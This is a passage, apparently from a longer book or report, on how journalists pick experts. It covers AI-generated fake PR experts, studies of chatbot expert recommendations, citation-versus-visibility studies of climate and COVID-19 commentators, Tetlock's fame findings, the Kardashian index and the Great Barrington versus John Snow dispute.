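Companies that send journalists quotations from an "expert" usually do so to rank higher in search results. Search engines such as Google treat a link from a respected website as a sign that the linked page is worth reading. If a newspaper prints a gardening tip and links to the company that sent it, the company's pages can move up the results and attract more customers. Supplying a quotation is a cheap way to get such a link.

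It makes no difference to the company whether the advice is right, so its endorsement of a tip is almost no evidence that the tip is correct. Some of the advice may still be sound, since much of it probably repeats common knowledge.

AI has made fake experts easier to create. It can supply a portrait and a plausible reply within minutes, while a real specialist may need an hour just to read the study. Waugh reports that in October 2025, after someone shared a link to the request platform Pressflow on X, 37 people signed up within a couple of hours. The surge was unusual, and Pressflow rejected 25 of the applicants because it doubted they were authentic.

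In February 2026, Press Gazette tried to measure how often newspapers quote doubtful experts. Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, examined 50 articles from each of five British titles: *The Sun*, the *Daily Express*, the *Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Star*. Of the 250 articles, 24 (9.6%) relied on experts who did not exist, could not be traced or were not named. One company admitted that its widely quoted travel writer was not a real person and called her "an editorial byline and representative voice".

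The 9.6% figure comes from five titles that Press Gazette chose because it had caught them publishing such material before, so it does not apply to British journalism in general. Its research partner, the public relations company NeoMam Studios, then searched for stories containing phrases such as "expert warns", which are more typical of lifestyle advice than of science reporting. The count also combines different problems, since a person nobody can find online may still be real.

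Press Gazette later corrected its list by removing a relationships expert from the dating website Illicit Encounters. It had questioned her because porn actresses used the same photograph, but the company replied that it had not supplied the photograph and that she had worked in the industry for 14 years. Her removal may be why the article gives a total of 24 although its figures for the individual newspapers add up to 25.

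Waugh and Ponsford found many more stories quoting real people outside their expertise than stories quoting fake experts, though they left these real people out of the 24. In one story, an e-commerce specialist from a carpet company gave advice on pest control. This is a commercial form of the trespassing described earlier, and it is harder to stop than fake experts because an editor who checks only that the person exists will find nothing wrong.

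*The Sun* deleted five of the seven articles Press Gazette had flagged, and both it and the *Daily Mail* declined to comment. Reach, which publishes the *Mirror*, said many of the examples dated from before it introduced stricter policies. It had drawn up a directory of trusted public relations agencies and was considering blocking all emails from some others. But Reach also said established agencies it had trusted had recently sent it fake quotes, so a directory needs constant checking.

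Britain's two main public relations associations asked journalists to consult their membership registers. One of the associations argued that fake sources make work harder for tens of thousands of honest publicists, according to Waugh (2026), in *PR bodies launch campaign against fake experts after Press Gazette investigation*. A register can confirm that a publicist has signed a code of conduct, but not that the publicist's client has relevant expertise. Alex Cassidy of NeoMam suggested looking for combinations of warning signs, such as a vague job title, a single odd-looking portrait and a reluctance to put the expert on the phone. A short call would expose many fakes, but Cassidy said that unrealistic deadlines discourage journalists from checking.

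In September 2026, Waugh reported in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated* that another widely quoted expert was not real. That month, Press Gazette launched a product to protect publishers from misleading AI-generated content, which Ponsford (2026) announced in *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*. Press Gazette now has a commercial interest in the subject, which is a reason to look closely at its estimates, but the admissions and deletions by the companies involved do not depend on its word.

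### Asking a language model for an expert

Reporters can now ask a chatbot whom to call instead of using a contact list. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in physics. They asked six language models, the programs behind chatbots, to name physicists of various kinds, such as the most influential, those in a particular subfield, or those early in their careers. They repeated the requests three times a day for about a month, then compared the names with publication records from the American Physical Society.

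For several kinds of request, more than 80% of the names from most models belonged to real physicists. The models did worse at finding people who met a specific condition. When the team asked for physicists active in a given decade, fewer than 75% of the suggestions had been active then. Even the best model matched the requested career stage only slightly more than half the time. The share of invented names is uncertain, because some people missing from the records may have been real scientists who published elsewhere.

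The models favoured physicists who were already prominent. The physicists they named had published more than most, and about half of one model's recommendations included Nobel laureates. Physicists based in the United States made up 30% of the reference group but more than half of the recommendations for every kind of request. Judging by scientists' names, the models also overrepresented white scientists and underrepresented Asian scientists.

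The wording of the questions explains only part of this preference. Anyone who asks for the "most influential" physicists should expect to get highly cited ones, but most of the models were also better at finding senior researchers than early-career ones when the team asked for each group separately. Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, tested three commercial models on 100,000 physicists and found that whether the models recognized a physicist depended strongly on measures of impact such as citations.

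Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in a follow-up also called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, tested 22 models and gave two of Google's Gemini models access to web search. With search, the names were about as accurate as before or slightly more so, but the lists were less diverse in gender and ethnicity. Explicitly asking for a more diverse list broadened the selection but made the names less accurate.

The answer can also depend on the user's stated country. In a third study with the same main title, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) sent 43 models nearly 930,000 requests covering six disciplines. Each request described the user as a student or a recruiter in one of five countries. The country affected the results, but the user's role and language made almost no difference. Requests that placed the user in South Africa produced less accurate lists. Requests that placed the user in Japan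 produced highly accurate lists, but the scientists on them were similar to one another and mostly very productive.

Not every study found the same biases. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) tested models including ChatGPT and Claude on artificial intelligence and machine learning, and found no statistically significant differences from the real population by gender, race or type of country. The models were still biased toward highly cited work. The results may vary by field, and a difference that is not statistically significant may still exist.

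The models in these studies are older than the best ones available in late 2026, which probably invent fewer names. But a model that names only real scientists can still keep suggesting the famous ones. For the preservative story, the reporter would do better to ask a model for recent papers on food additives and kidney damage, check that the papers exist, and write to their authors. If one of them answers before five o'clock, she may have found a relevant expert whom no newspaper has quoted.

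## How the experts in the news compare with their field

Newsroom habits give us reason to expect that quoted experts differ from the rest of their field, but they don't show by how much. Researchers have measured the difference mainly for climate change and COVID-19, usually by comparing how often people appear in the media with how often other scientists cite them. Their results are mixed, partly because the teams used different methods to choose the people they compared.

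### Climate contrarians and highly cited scientists

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared media coverage of two groups of 386 people. One group consisted of contrarians, people known for publicly disputing the science of climate change or its consequences. They were drawn from three lists: keynote speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank; lead authors of a 2015 report written to rival those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change; and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. The other group consisted of the 386 scientists most cited for research on climate change. The team counted the articles that featured each group, among about 100,000 on climate change published up to 2016 in newspapers, news sites and blogs.

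| People compared | Media sources | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists | Who led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 386 in each group | All | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians, by 49% |
| All 386 in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians, by 0.8% |
| 224 in each group, all with publications | All | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians, by 5% |
| 224 in each group, all with publications | 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists, by 38% |

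Nearly all of the contrarians' 49% lead came from outside the 30 mainstream outlets. Many of the contrarians were politicians or business people, and only 224 of the 386 had a publication in the team's database of climate research. By our count from the table, 863 of the 2,482 mainstream articles about contrarians, or 35%, featured only people without such a publication. A newspaper that reports a senator's speech on climate change has not chosen the senator as a scientific expert. When the team compared the 224 published contrarians with the 224 most cited scientists, the scientists had much more coverage in the mainstream outlets.

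Part of the gap came from how the team chose the two groups. They took many of the contrarians from lists of people who speak in public, but chose the scientists by their citations, whether or not they had ever spoken to a reporter. If we picked 100 people who campaign against a food preservative and the 100 most cited researchers on kidney damage, the campaigners would probably get more coverage even if every journalist chose sources fairly. The scientists in the study appeared in a median of 5 articles, compared with 22.5 for the contrarians.

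The choice of groups also guaranteed that the scientists would have the better research records, since the team had selected them for their citations. The 224 scientists had 7.6 times as many citations as the 224 contrarians. Petersen and colleagues tried to allow for this by dividing each person's number of media articles by their number of publications. The average was 15.4 for the published contrarians and about 1 for the top scientists. It was 1.7 for the 162 scientists lower on the list, so the result does not depend on the most eminent researchers, although those 162 were also selected for their citations.

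Because the groups are the same size, we also can't use the counts to work out what share of the coverage went to contrarians. The team found 386 prominent contrarians by merging whole lists, but took its 386 scientists from a field of more than 50,000 authors. In the mainstream outlets, the published contrarians had 42% of the articles in the last row of the table. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that other climate scientists had appeared in a further 10,000 articles. The contrarians' share would then fall to about 12%. An earlier study that Petersen and colleagues cite found that 2–3% of climate researchers were unconvinced that humans are changing the climate, so even a 12% share of the articles would be well above that.

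An article also counted if it only mentioned someone, perhaps to criticize them. The team read 2,256 articles from six large American and British news organizations more closely and found that people in both groups appeared most often in passing mentions. Most of the quotations with scientific content came from the scientists.

Petersen and colleagues suggest that the near-equal totals in the mainstream outlets may reflect false balance, giving two sides similar space when expert opinion is heavily on one side. If so, most of it occurred across articles rather than within them. Only about 7% of the articles they examined featured people from both lists, though the figure was 12% in *The Wall Street Journal*. These are minimum figures for how often an article included both sides, because some might have balanced a listed contrarian with a scientist who was not on the list.

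### Citation records of COVID-19 experts

The pandemic allowed researchers to start with people already in the news and then look up their research. Ioannidis, Tezel and Jagsi (2021) did this for 140 people in four countries in *Overall and COVID-19-specific citation impact of highly visible COVID-19 media experts*. The American group was all 76 scientists who appeared in prime time on CNN, Fox News or MSNBC over about five weeks in May and June 2020. The other names came from lists of prominent experts in the European press.

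| Country | Visible experts | In the top 2% of their discipline by citations | Had published on COVID-19 by August 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 76 | 23 | 37 |
| Denmark | 50 | 10 | 15 |
| Greece | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Switzerland | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The team called this a "worrisome disconnect" between media expertise and scholarship. It found 55 scientists in the United States whose work on COVID-19 ranked higher by citations than that of any of the 76 on cable news. But the medical blog Science-Based Medicine considered the same figures reassuring. If television producers had picked scientists at random, about 2% of those chosen would have been in the top 2%, but 30% were.

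Most of the visible experts were not among the most cited, but highly cited scientists were far more likely than others to be on television. The fifteenfold difference probably exaggerates how well producers chose, because the ranking covers about eight million authors worldwide, including anyone with at least five papers. Producers looking for a senior American professor would have found many people in the top 2% without trying to.

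The figures for COVID-19 publications are harder to interpret. The team checked more than a year after the American broadcasts, so probably fewer than 37 of the 76 had published on the disease when they spoke. Seven of the 50 experts on the Danish list had commented only on other subjects, and leaving them out raises the Danish share from 30% to about 35%. As in Italy, some experts were in the news because of their official positions. Søren Brostrøm, the head of Denmark's health authority, had 9,324 mentions in 2020, about 25 a day. Others were doctors who treated patients.

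Citations were also a poor measure of who the relevant experts were. Bill Gates ranked 212th in the world for the impact of his COVID-19 publications, twelve places above Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's institute for infectious diseases. Science-Based Medicine objected that the study had lumped all COVID-19 research together. A molecular virologist who studies how the virus enters cells may be a bad choice to comment on mask mandates, even if other researchers cite the work often.

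Ioannidis and colleagues also complained that the media overlooked highly cited women. In Greece, women made up 2 of the 12 visible experts but 22 of the 64 scientists who ranked above the leading expert on the list for COVID-19 research. In the United States, however, women made up 24% of the scientists on cable news and only 18% of the 55 who ranked above them.

The team also described a Japanese study of the 11 medical experts who appeared most often on television in the first half of 2020. Only one had published on COVID-19 by that August, and five had done so a year later. Seven had received money from drug companies in 2017, about $317,000 in total. Knowing about these payments, which citation records don't show, would have given viewers a reason to check whether an expert's advice favoured one of those companies.

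### COVID-19 compared with earlier pandemics

The German results were more favourable to journalists. Leidecker-Sandmann, Attar and Lehmkuhl, in *Selected by expertise?*, examined coverage by the news agency dpa, two national newspapers and the magazine *Der Spiegel*. They compared 126 biomedical experts from the first half of 2020 with 104 from coverage of bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009–10. They measured standing mainly by the h-index, which is 20 for a scientist with 20 papers cited at least 20 times each.

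The average h-index was 35 for the COVID-19 experts and 19 for the experts in earlier pandemics. The COVID-19 experts' papers on virology and epidemiology had received an average of 41 citations each, compared with 28 for all papers in those fields. A few very highly cited people raised the experts' average, and the median expert averaged 29 citations per paper, about the same as the field. In the earlier pandemics, the median expert averaged 8, well below the field's average of 19.

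About 32% of the COVID-19 experts had published nothing on virology or epidemiology, slightly less than the 36% in the earlier coverage. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues point out that some of these experts were practising doctors, who can know a lot about a disease without doing research on it.

Part of the improvement may be an artifact of sampling. The team coded only a small sample of articles, and there were about 16 times as many articles on COVID-19 as on the earlier outbreaks. A small sample of such heavy coverage will mostly pick up experts who were quoted repeatedly, and may miss less distinguished ones who appeared once or twice. If the experts quoted most often also had the strongest records, the sample would make the whole group look better than it was.

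But the improvement may also be real. The team suggests, plausibly, that leading scientists make time for journalists when a subject is important enough. The German Science Media Center may have helped too. Scientific and public attention to papers also seem to have been more closely linked during the pandemic. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* reports a correlation of 0.58 between citations and a media attention score for COVID-19 journal articles, compared with 0.43 for pre-pandemic articles.

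The German and American studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A virologist who had spent twenty years on other coronaviruses, but had not yet published on the new one, would count as an expert in the German study and not in the American count of COVID-19 publications. One team also studied mostly newspapers and a news agency, while the other studied cable television. In both countries, quoted scientists had better citation records than scientists in general, but at least a large minority of them had not published on the subject as the researchers defined it.

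Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also describe older research that found only weak links between expertise and coverage. In a 1981 study of the American debate over marijuana, 69% of the scientists in the news had no citations on the subject in scientific journals. In a 1987 study, 61% of scientists had given interviews on topics that had little or nothing to do with their research. Two of the German researchers had also examined coverage of antibiotic resistance, influenza and Ebola between 1993 and 2015. They found that science desks chose significantly more distinguished scientists than other departments of the same news organizations. Readers can therefore expect better-qualified sources in an article by a science reporter than in one by a political reporter.

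German readers also heard from government more than from science. In the COVID-19 articles, politicians and government officials received about 41% of all references to people and institutions. Scientists and others connected with science received about 17%, compared with 50% in the earlier coverage. The scientific references covered 189 people, but 17% of those references went to the top 1%, or about two people. The best known were the virologist Christian Drosten and Lothar Wieler, the head of the national public health institute.

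### Whether visible scientists kept to their subjects

Joubert, Guenther and colleagues, in *‘Pandem-icons’*, looked at whether fame leads scientists to comment on things they have never studied. They chose the scientist they considered most visible in each of 16 countries during 2020. Most kept to their own specialties, but those from Australia, Brazil, Germany, Israel and Spain discussed a wider range of research on COVID-19. The Australian, the Nobel laureate Peter Doherty, made it clear when he was leaving his own area. The Brazilian and the Israeli mainly left theirs when people asked them for advice on policy.

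This is a better record than in the Italian newspapers, where distinguished scientists gave their views on a war and a song contest. But Joubert and colleagues studied only the most prominent person in each country. Ten of the 16 already held high-profile positions before the pandemic, and someone who speaks for a health ministry has a strong reason to stay on the subject. A less prominent commentator who accepts every invitation may behave differently. Nearly a third of the experts (five of 16) also went outside their expertise, though only mildly, since they were commenting on other research about the same disease.

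### Twitter posts and the research they cited

On social media, anyone can reach the public without a reporter, including scientists. *Here's Your Evidence* (Efstratiou, Efstratiou and colleagues, 2024) examined whether 1.24 million posts on Twitter (now X) that linked to COVID-19 research reflected the balance of that research. The research consisted of about 25,000 preprints, which are papers that scientists put online before other researchers have reviewed them, along with any versions that journals later published.

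To estimate that balance, two of the researchers read the abstracts of 200 randomly chosen preprints on each of four topics and judged whether each abstract supported or opposed the guidance of official health institutions. For example, an abstract counted as contrarian if it cast doubt on the safety of vaccines or supported a drug that the World Health Organization advised against. The team left out unclear abstracts, which made up 14% to 29% of each sample.

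The researchers classified each post by whether the user who wrote it followed or opposed official guidance. They labelled 200 users by reading their posts. A computer model then labelled the other users based on who retweeted whom, and its labels matched the human ones 98% of the time. About 29% of the 346,000 users were contrarian.

| Topic | Contrarian share of papers | Share of posts by contrarian users | Ratio | Contrarian share of the 20 most mentioned papers |
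|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 4.2% | 45.4% | 10.8 | 50% |
| Masks, lockdowns and other measures | 6.5% | 21.7% | 3.3 | 31% |
| Dangers of the disease | 5.8% | 29.6% | 5.1 | 28% |
| Drug treatments | 23.8% | 51.3% | 2.2 | 68% |

On all four topics, contrarian users wrote a much larger share of the posts than we would expect from the research. Someone who judged scientific opinion on vaccines from these posts would have thought the field was almost evenly divided.

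The exact ratios are less reliable. The vaccine sample contained only six or seven contrarian papers, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large, and the ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 20. The two columns also measure different things. When a contrarian user linked to a favourable vaccine study to attack it, the post counted as contrarian, although the study itself counted as favourable.

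"Consensus" here means agreement with official guidance in published abstracts, which is not the same as agreement among scientists. Like other counts of papers, this measure gives more weight to researchers who publish more. The coders also applied the guidance in force when they read the abstracts, although some of the papers were written under earlier guidance. A study that found a vaccine less effective against a new variant might look contrarian even if its authors recommended the vaccine. Before the two coders discussed their differences, they agreed only moderately well, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

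Much of the distortion came from a few popular papers. The 20 most mentioned papers on each topic drew between 33% and 73% of mentions, and half of the top 20 on vaccines were contrarian. More generally, a randomly chosen contrarian paper had a 68.5% chance of getting more mentions than a randomly chosen paper on the other side. Users could give a false picture of the research by choosing which studies to share, even if they described each study accurately.

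### Influential accounts and a coordinated network

*Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (Efstratiou, Russo and Luceri, March 2026) used the same posts to identify the most influential accounts. The researchers adapted the h-index, so that an account with a score of 10 had written at least ten posts with at least ten retweets each. They then examined the top 1%, or 764 accounts.

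Of these influential accounts, 80.6% were pro-consensus, compared with 70.8% of users in general. "Pro-consensus" again means that the user followed official guidance. The labels came from the earlier study, so the two results are not independent. They are compatible, because the earlier study counted everyone's posts and this one examined only the most influential users. Someone who followed only the top accounts would have got a more accurate picture than someone who read everything, but would still have seen more opposition to vaccines than there was in the research.

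The credentials of these accounts offer a test of the advice to check who is speaking.

| Who ran the account | Pro-consensus | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 166 | 31 |
| Scientists working in fields related to COVID-19 | 207 | 28 |
| Science communicators and organizations | 124 | 7 |
| Others, including experts in unrelated fields | 119 | 82 |

About 61% of the pro-consensus accounts belonged to physicians or scientists, but so did 40% of the contrarian ones. Learning that an influential account belonged to a physician or scientist therefore multiplied the odds that it was pro-consensus by only about 1.5, raising the probability from 81% to 86%. A reader would have learned little by confirming that a contrarian doctor was in fact a doctor. Checking credentials was more useful for spotting accounts without relevant ones, 41% of which were contrarian.

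The team also found a network of 306 accounts that repeatedly retweeted the same posts within the same half hour. Of these, 295 (96.4%) were contrarian. They retweeted 78% of the influential contrarian accounts at least once, but only 15% of the influential pro-consensus ones. The person they promoted most, a cardiologist who opposed the vaccines, ranked only 385th by retweets in the whole discussion.

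Efstratiou and colleagues found no sign that bots ran the network, and they could not tell whether its members had planned their activity or simply followed the same people. In either case, retweets from these accounts were poor evidence that an expert had wide support. Hundreds of users may have retweeted the cardiologist's posts, but most would have retweeted only someone on their own side.

For papers that received heavy attention both on Twitter and in the news, discussion among influential Twitter accounts typically peaked about a day before news coverage. This fits the idea that reporters look for stories and sources on social media, but it does not prove it, because an article takes longer to write than a post.

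### Fame and accuracy

These studies measured experts' standing, their agreement with official guidance, or whether they had published on a subject, but none checked whether the experts were right.

The best-known evidence on fame and accuracy comes from politics. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. From the 1980s on, he collected more than 80,000 of their forecasts, such as whether a government would fall or an economy would grow, and compared them with what happened. Years of experience and a doctorate made almost no difference to their accuracy, but experts with more Google search results gave probabilities that were further from how often the events happened.

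Tetlock found this pattern across a group, and it tells us little about any one expert. A consistent pattern can also be weak. If the correlation between fame and accuracy were, say, −0.2, the less famous of two randomly chosen experts would be the better forecaster only about 56% of the time. So fame gives an outsider only a weak reason to think an expert is wrong, and no reason to think the expert is right.

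The finding may apply more to some scientific questions than to others. Tetlock's experts were predicting events with many causes, and they had no experiments to rely on. A chemist who tells a reporter how a preservative breaks down is describing something laboratories have measured many times, and being famous is unlikely to make the answer worse. Forecasts of how many people an epidemic will kill are more like Tetlock's questions.

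Why an expert is famous also matters. Tetlock thought the media favoured people with one big idea and a confident story, who tended to forecast worse than people who drew on many ideas and changed their minds. Journalists who want a clear opinion from a scientist may select for overconfidence in the same way. But Brostrøm was in the Danish news every day because of his office, so his fame is no sign that he was overconfident.

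Tetlock's comparison was also among experts, so it does not suggest that the public would do better without them. Ioannidis and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, who asked experts and laypeople to predict the size of the COVID-19 pandemic. The experts did better, but they were often wrong because they underestimated their uncertainty. The study did not compare famous experts with obscure ones. For forecasts like this, an outsider has good reason to prefer an expert's estimate to a layperson's, and to assume that the range of possible outcomes is wider than the expert says.

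## What follower counts show about a scientist

Tetlock measured fame by counting Google results. Social media follower counts are a simpler measure, and reporters looking for a source can see them on every profile. Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *Political expression of academics on Twitter*, cite a 2019 industry survey in which 60% of journalists went to digital sources first and 22% gave priority to Twitter. A scientist may have a large following for explaining things well, holding an important office or picking fights. The best-known attempt to say how many followers a scientist should have was originally meant as a joke.

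### Hall's K-index

Neil Hall, a genome researcher at the University of Liverpool, worried that some scientists were famous for being famous, like the television celebrity Kim Kardashian. He had heard someone suggest inviting a speaker to a meeting because the speaker would tweet about it and more people would come. Hall (2014), in *The Kardashian index*, recorded the Twitter followers and citations of 40 scientists and fitted a curve to them:

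expected followers = 43.3 × C^0.32

The Kardashian index, or K-index, is a scientist's actual number of followers divided by the number expected from their citation count (C). A K-index of 1 is typical. Hall called anyone above 5 a "Science Kardashian", whose public profile might rest on "shaky foundations". He suggested that colleagues were undervaluing anyone with a very low score.

For a scientist with 100 citations, C^0.32 is about 4.37, so the expected number of followers is about 189. For one with 10,000 citations it is about 825. If the second scientist has 50,000 followers, K is 50,000/825, or about 61.

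| Citations | Expected followers | Followers at which K reaches 5 | K with 50,000 followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 452 | 553 |
| 100 | 189 | 945 | 265 |
| 1,000 | 395 | 1,974 | 127 |
| 10,000 | 825 | 4,125 | 61 |
| 100,000 | 1,724 | 8,619 | 29 |

Citations have little effect on K, because a tenfold increase in citations only about doubles the expected following. To bring K down to 5, a scientist with 50,000 followers would need roughly 24 million citations, about a hundred times as many as the most cited of the nearly 100,000 academics in Garg and Fetzer's data. In practice, anyone with a large following counts as a Science Kardashian, whatever they have published.

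A follower count is also easy to inflate. If a scientist with 10,000 citations and 1,000 followers bought 10,000 fake followers, K would rise from 1.2 to 13 without the account gaining any real readers. Retweets can be inflated too, as the coordinated network described earlier shows.

Hall chose the 40 scientists himself and called the selection "randomish". He looked for people who had been on Twitter for some time and left out people who had written the biggest genome papers, because their citation counts were so high. He had meant to collect more data but stopped because it was taking too long. A different 40 scientists might have produced quite a different curve. He also gave no reason for setting the cutoff at 5.

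He called the exercise "just a bit of fun" and asked readers not to take it as typical of his research. In a later tweet, quoted in The Common Reader's *Keeping Up With The Khemists*, he wrote that the index was a joke, that "metrics are daft" and that popularity is not a good measure either. But he also had a serious point: the top tweet on a subject will come from the person with the most followers, who may not be an expert.

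### Objections to the index

Many scientists on Twitter disliked the joke, and the LSE Impact blog reprinted three of their replies. Kathryn Clancy, an anthropologist, objected that it "punches down". In her view, scientists with long publication lists and low scores tend to be older, white and male, and to doubt that outreach is worth the time, while the people Hall was mocking tend to be younger and less powerful.

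Her point about seniority fits the formula. A doctoral student with ten citations reaches the warning line at 452 followers, while a professor with 10,000 citations can have more than 4,000 before reaching it. Citations take years to accumulate, so a high K may only mean that a scientist is early in their career.

The evidence on gender is less clear, and Hall's sample of 14 hand-picked women is too small and selective to settle the question. Eleven of them had fewer followers than the curve predicted, and only one had a highly inflated following. Hall suggested that scientists might still be ignoring women, or that women might promote themselves less. Contrary to Hall's result, Clancy expected high scores to be more common among women.

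The neuroscientist Jean-François Gariépy questioned the idea that tweeting is separate from science. Over four years, he had sent tens of thousands of readers to published research and answered hundreds of questions from the public. He argued that if someone who does this has many followers and few citations, the citation count may leave out something valuable. Micah Allen, another neuroscientist, added that scientists on Twitter help colleagues find good papers among the thousands that appear.

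A high K can result from a large following or from few citations, and the score alone does not show which. The surgeon David Gorski, who blogs as Orac, calculated his own K as 104 or 118, depending on which database counted his citations. He had more than 69,000 followers and regarded the score as a sign of success on Twitter rather than failure in research.

### What the two COVID-19 declarations proposed

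In 2022 the index came up in a dispute about pandemic policy. On 4 October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public, Martin Kulldorff of Harvard, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford signed the *Great Barrington Declaration*. The American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market think tank, had hosted them in Great Barrington, Massachusetts.

The three argued that lockdowns were doing serious harm, for instance through missed childhood vaccinations and cancer screenings, and that young and working-class people bore most of it. Since the risk of death was more than a thousand times higher for the old and infirm than for the young, they proposed "focused protection". People at low risk would return to normal life, with schools, universities and restaurants open, and would build immunity by catching the virus. Nursing homes would test visitors and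 rely on staff who were already immune, and older people living at home would have their groceries delivered. The approach would end when the population reached herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune for the rate of new infections to be stable.

The John Snow Memorandum appeared later that month in *The Lancet* as a letter titled *Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic*. In it, Alwan, Burgess and colleagues called the herd immunity approach "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence". In the full text, republished by the Global Sepsis Alliance, they warned that uncontrolled spread among the young would cause illness and death throughout the population and could overwhelm hospitals. Nobody knew how long immunity lasted after an infection. The vulnerable made up as much as 30% of the population in some regions, and the group wrote that isolating so many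 people for long was practically impossible and highly unethical. They called instead for restrictions to bring infections down to a low level, followed by testing, contact tracing and support for people in isolation until vaccines arrived.

Despite its title, the letter gave no count of the scientists who agreed with it. The Great Barrington website published totals, but people chose for themselves whether to sign as scientists, doctors or concerned citizens. The BMJ reported that almost 6,300 scientists and medical practitioners had signed within two days of publication. By April 2021 the site listed 13,796 medical and public health scientists but gave names and affiliations for only 443 of them. The John Snow site listed 3,600 names.

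### Ioannidis's comparison

John Ioannidis, who had earlier compared television experts' citation records, wanted to know whether the Great Barrington Declaration was a minority view among experts, as its opponents often said. *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow* (Ioannidis, 2022) compared the declaration's 47 original key signatories with the 34 of the John Snow Memorandum. It counted people as "top-cited" mainly if they were in the top 2% of their scientific field by a combined citation score. Ioannidis looked up the signatories' personal Twitter accounts in April 2021.

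| | Great Barrington (47 people) | John Snow (34 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-cited over whole career | 20 (43%) | 11 (32%) |
| Top-cited for 2019 alone | 19 (40%) | 14 (41%) |
| Top-cited by either measure | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Had a personal Twitter account | 19 (40%) | 34 (100%) |
| More than 30,000 followers | 4 (9%) | 17 (50%) |
| More than 50,000 followers | 3 (6%) | 10 (29%) |
| Median number of followers | 0 | 31,600 |

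Ioannidis described the share of top-cited scientists as modestly higher among Great Barrington signers, though the difference could be due to chance. The share is higher only when citations are counted over whole careers, and the groups are practically equal by the other two measures. In random samples of 30 names from the longer lists, five Great Barrington signers and three John Snow signers were top-cited, which is also too small a difference to mean much.

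By November 2021, 13 of the John Snow group and four of the Great Barrington group had more than 50,000 Twitter followers, a gap too large to be chance. Ioannidis concluded that both documents had many outstanding signers, and that the John Snow group's stronger social media presence may have made its view seem dominant. He wrote that the citation data "clearly contradicted" the claim that a vast majority of knowledgeable scientists supported that view.

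He also calculated K for the 13 people who had more than 50,000 followers in April and found scores from 363 to 2,569. Accounts of that size were certain to score far above 5, as the table of expected followers shows. K also did not separate the two camps. According to Orac, three of the 13 were Great Barrington signers, including the people with the lowest and highest scores. They were Kulldorff (363), the biophysicist and chemistry Nobel laureate Michael Levitt (451), and the oncologist Karol Sikora (2,569).

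Ioannidis was cautious about the index. He noted that Twitter had grown so much since 2014 that the old warning threshold no longer had the same meaning. He also wrote that neither signatures nor the signers' eminence can prove a document correct, and that the majority of the most influential scientists had signed neither document. He had already argued in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* that the number of signatories should not decide scientific truth.

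AIER, the institute that had hosted the declaration, was less careful. It asked on its website why the John Snow signers had managed to portray the declaration's supporters as oddballs. Its answer, taken from Ioannidis, was that the signers had more followers.

### Replies to Ioannidis

The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* that Ioannidis set out to find whether the declaration was a minority view among experts, but measured how eminent the signers were rather than what experts believe. As with other petitions, an outsider can learn almost nothing from the two lists about how opinion divides, since a side with only 10% of the specialists behind it could still find 40 eminent people to sign.

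Gelman at first thought the study was satire that used the silly index to mock all measures of eminence. His readers convinced him that Ioannidis was also trying to raise the standing of one side. Some critics complained that Ioannidis had analysed named people without their consent or an ethics review, but Gelman thought researchers should not need permission to study public information.

Being top-cited also does not make someone a relevant expert. The top-cited Great Barrington signers included philosophers, geographers and atmospheric scientists, while only the John Snow signers included top-cited virologists. Both groups had leading people in epidemiology and public health. Ioannidis saw the broader range of fields as a possible strength, since lockdowns affect much more than the spread of a virus. That is a fair argument about policy, but being highly cited in philosophy does not make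 someone an expert on how long immunity lasts.

The argument about Twitter also has problems. The follower counts date from six months after the documents appeared, and Ioannidis had no earlier ones. He thought the followings of many, if not most, of the signers had grown tremendously during the pandemic, so some of the John Snow group may have been popular because people already agreed with them. The organizers may also have found one another on Twitter, which would explain why all 34 had accounts.

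Twitter was also only one platform. *John Ioannidis vs. the “science Kardashian” and critics of the Great Barrington* (Orac, 2022) quotes a reader's response in the journal which found that Facebook users had shared the declaration's web address more than 700,000 times and the memorandum's about 10,000 times. The ratio is 70 to 1 in the other direction (the response put it at 700 to 1, apparently by mistake). Someone who followed the debate on Facebook could have formed the opposite impression of which side dominated.

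Orac believes the memorandum was closer to what most public health scientists thought. He was not neutral, since he had written an article against the declaration with one of the memorandum's signers. But some surveys asked experts directly. *Pandemic preparedness systems and diverging COVID-19 responses within similar public health regimes* found widespread support among experts in Denmark, Norway and Sweden for measures to suppress the virus, and a smaller group who favored focused protection. This fits Orac's view, at least for those three countries.

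Daniele Fanelli of the London School of Economics set up a website where academics could give their opinion of focused protection anonymously, without fear of a public row. LSE's *Probing academic consensus on COVID-19 mitigation* (2020) describes striking differences between countries and between men and women. The share of experts on each side may therefore have depended on the country surveyed.

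### Two large studies of scientists on Twitter

The dispute over the declarations involved 81 people. Researchers have since matched Twitter accounts to publication records on a much larger scale to test whether follower counts and citations generally correlate, and two studies from 2025 seem to have produced conflicting results.

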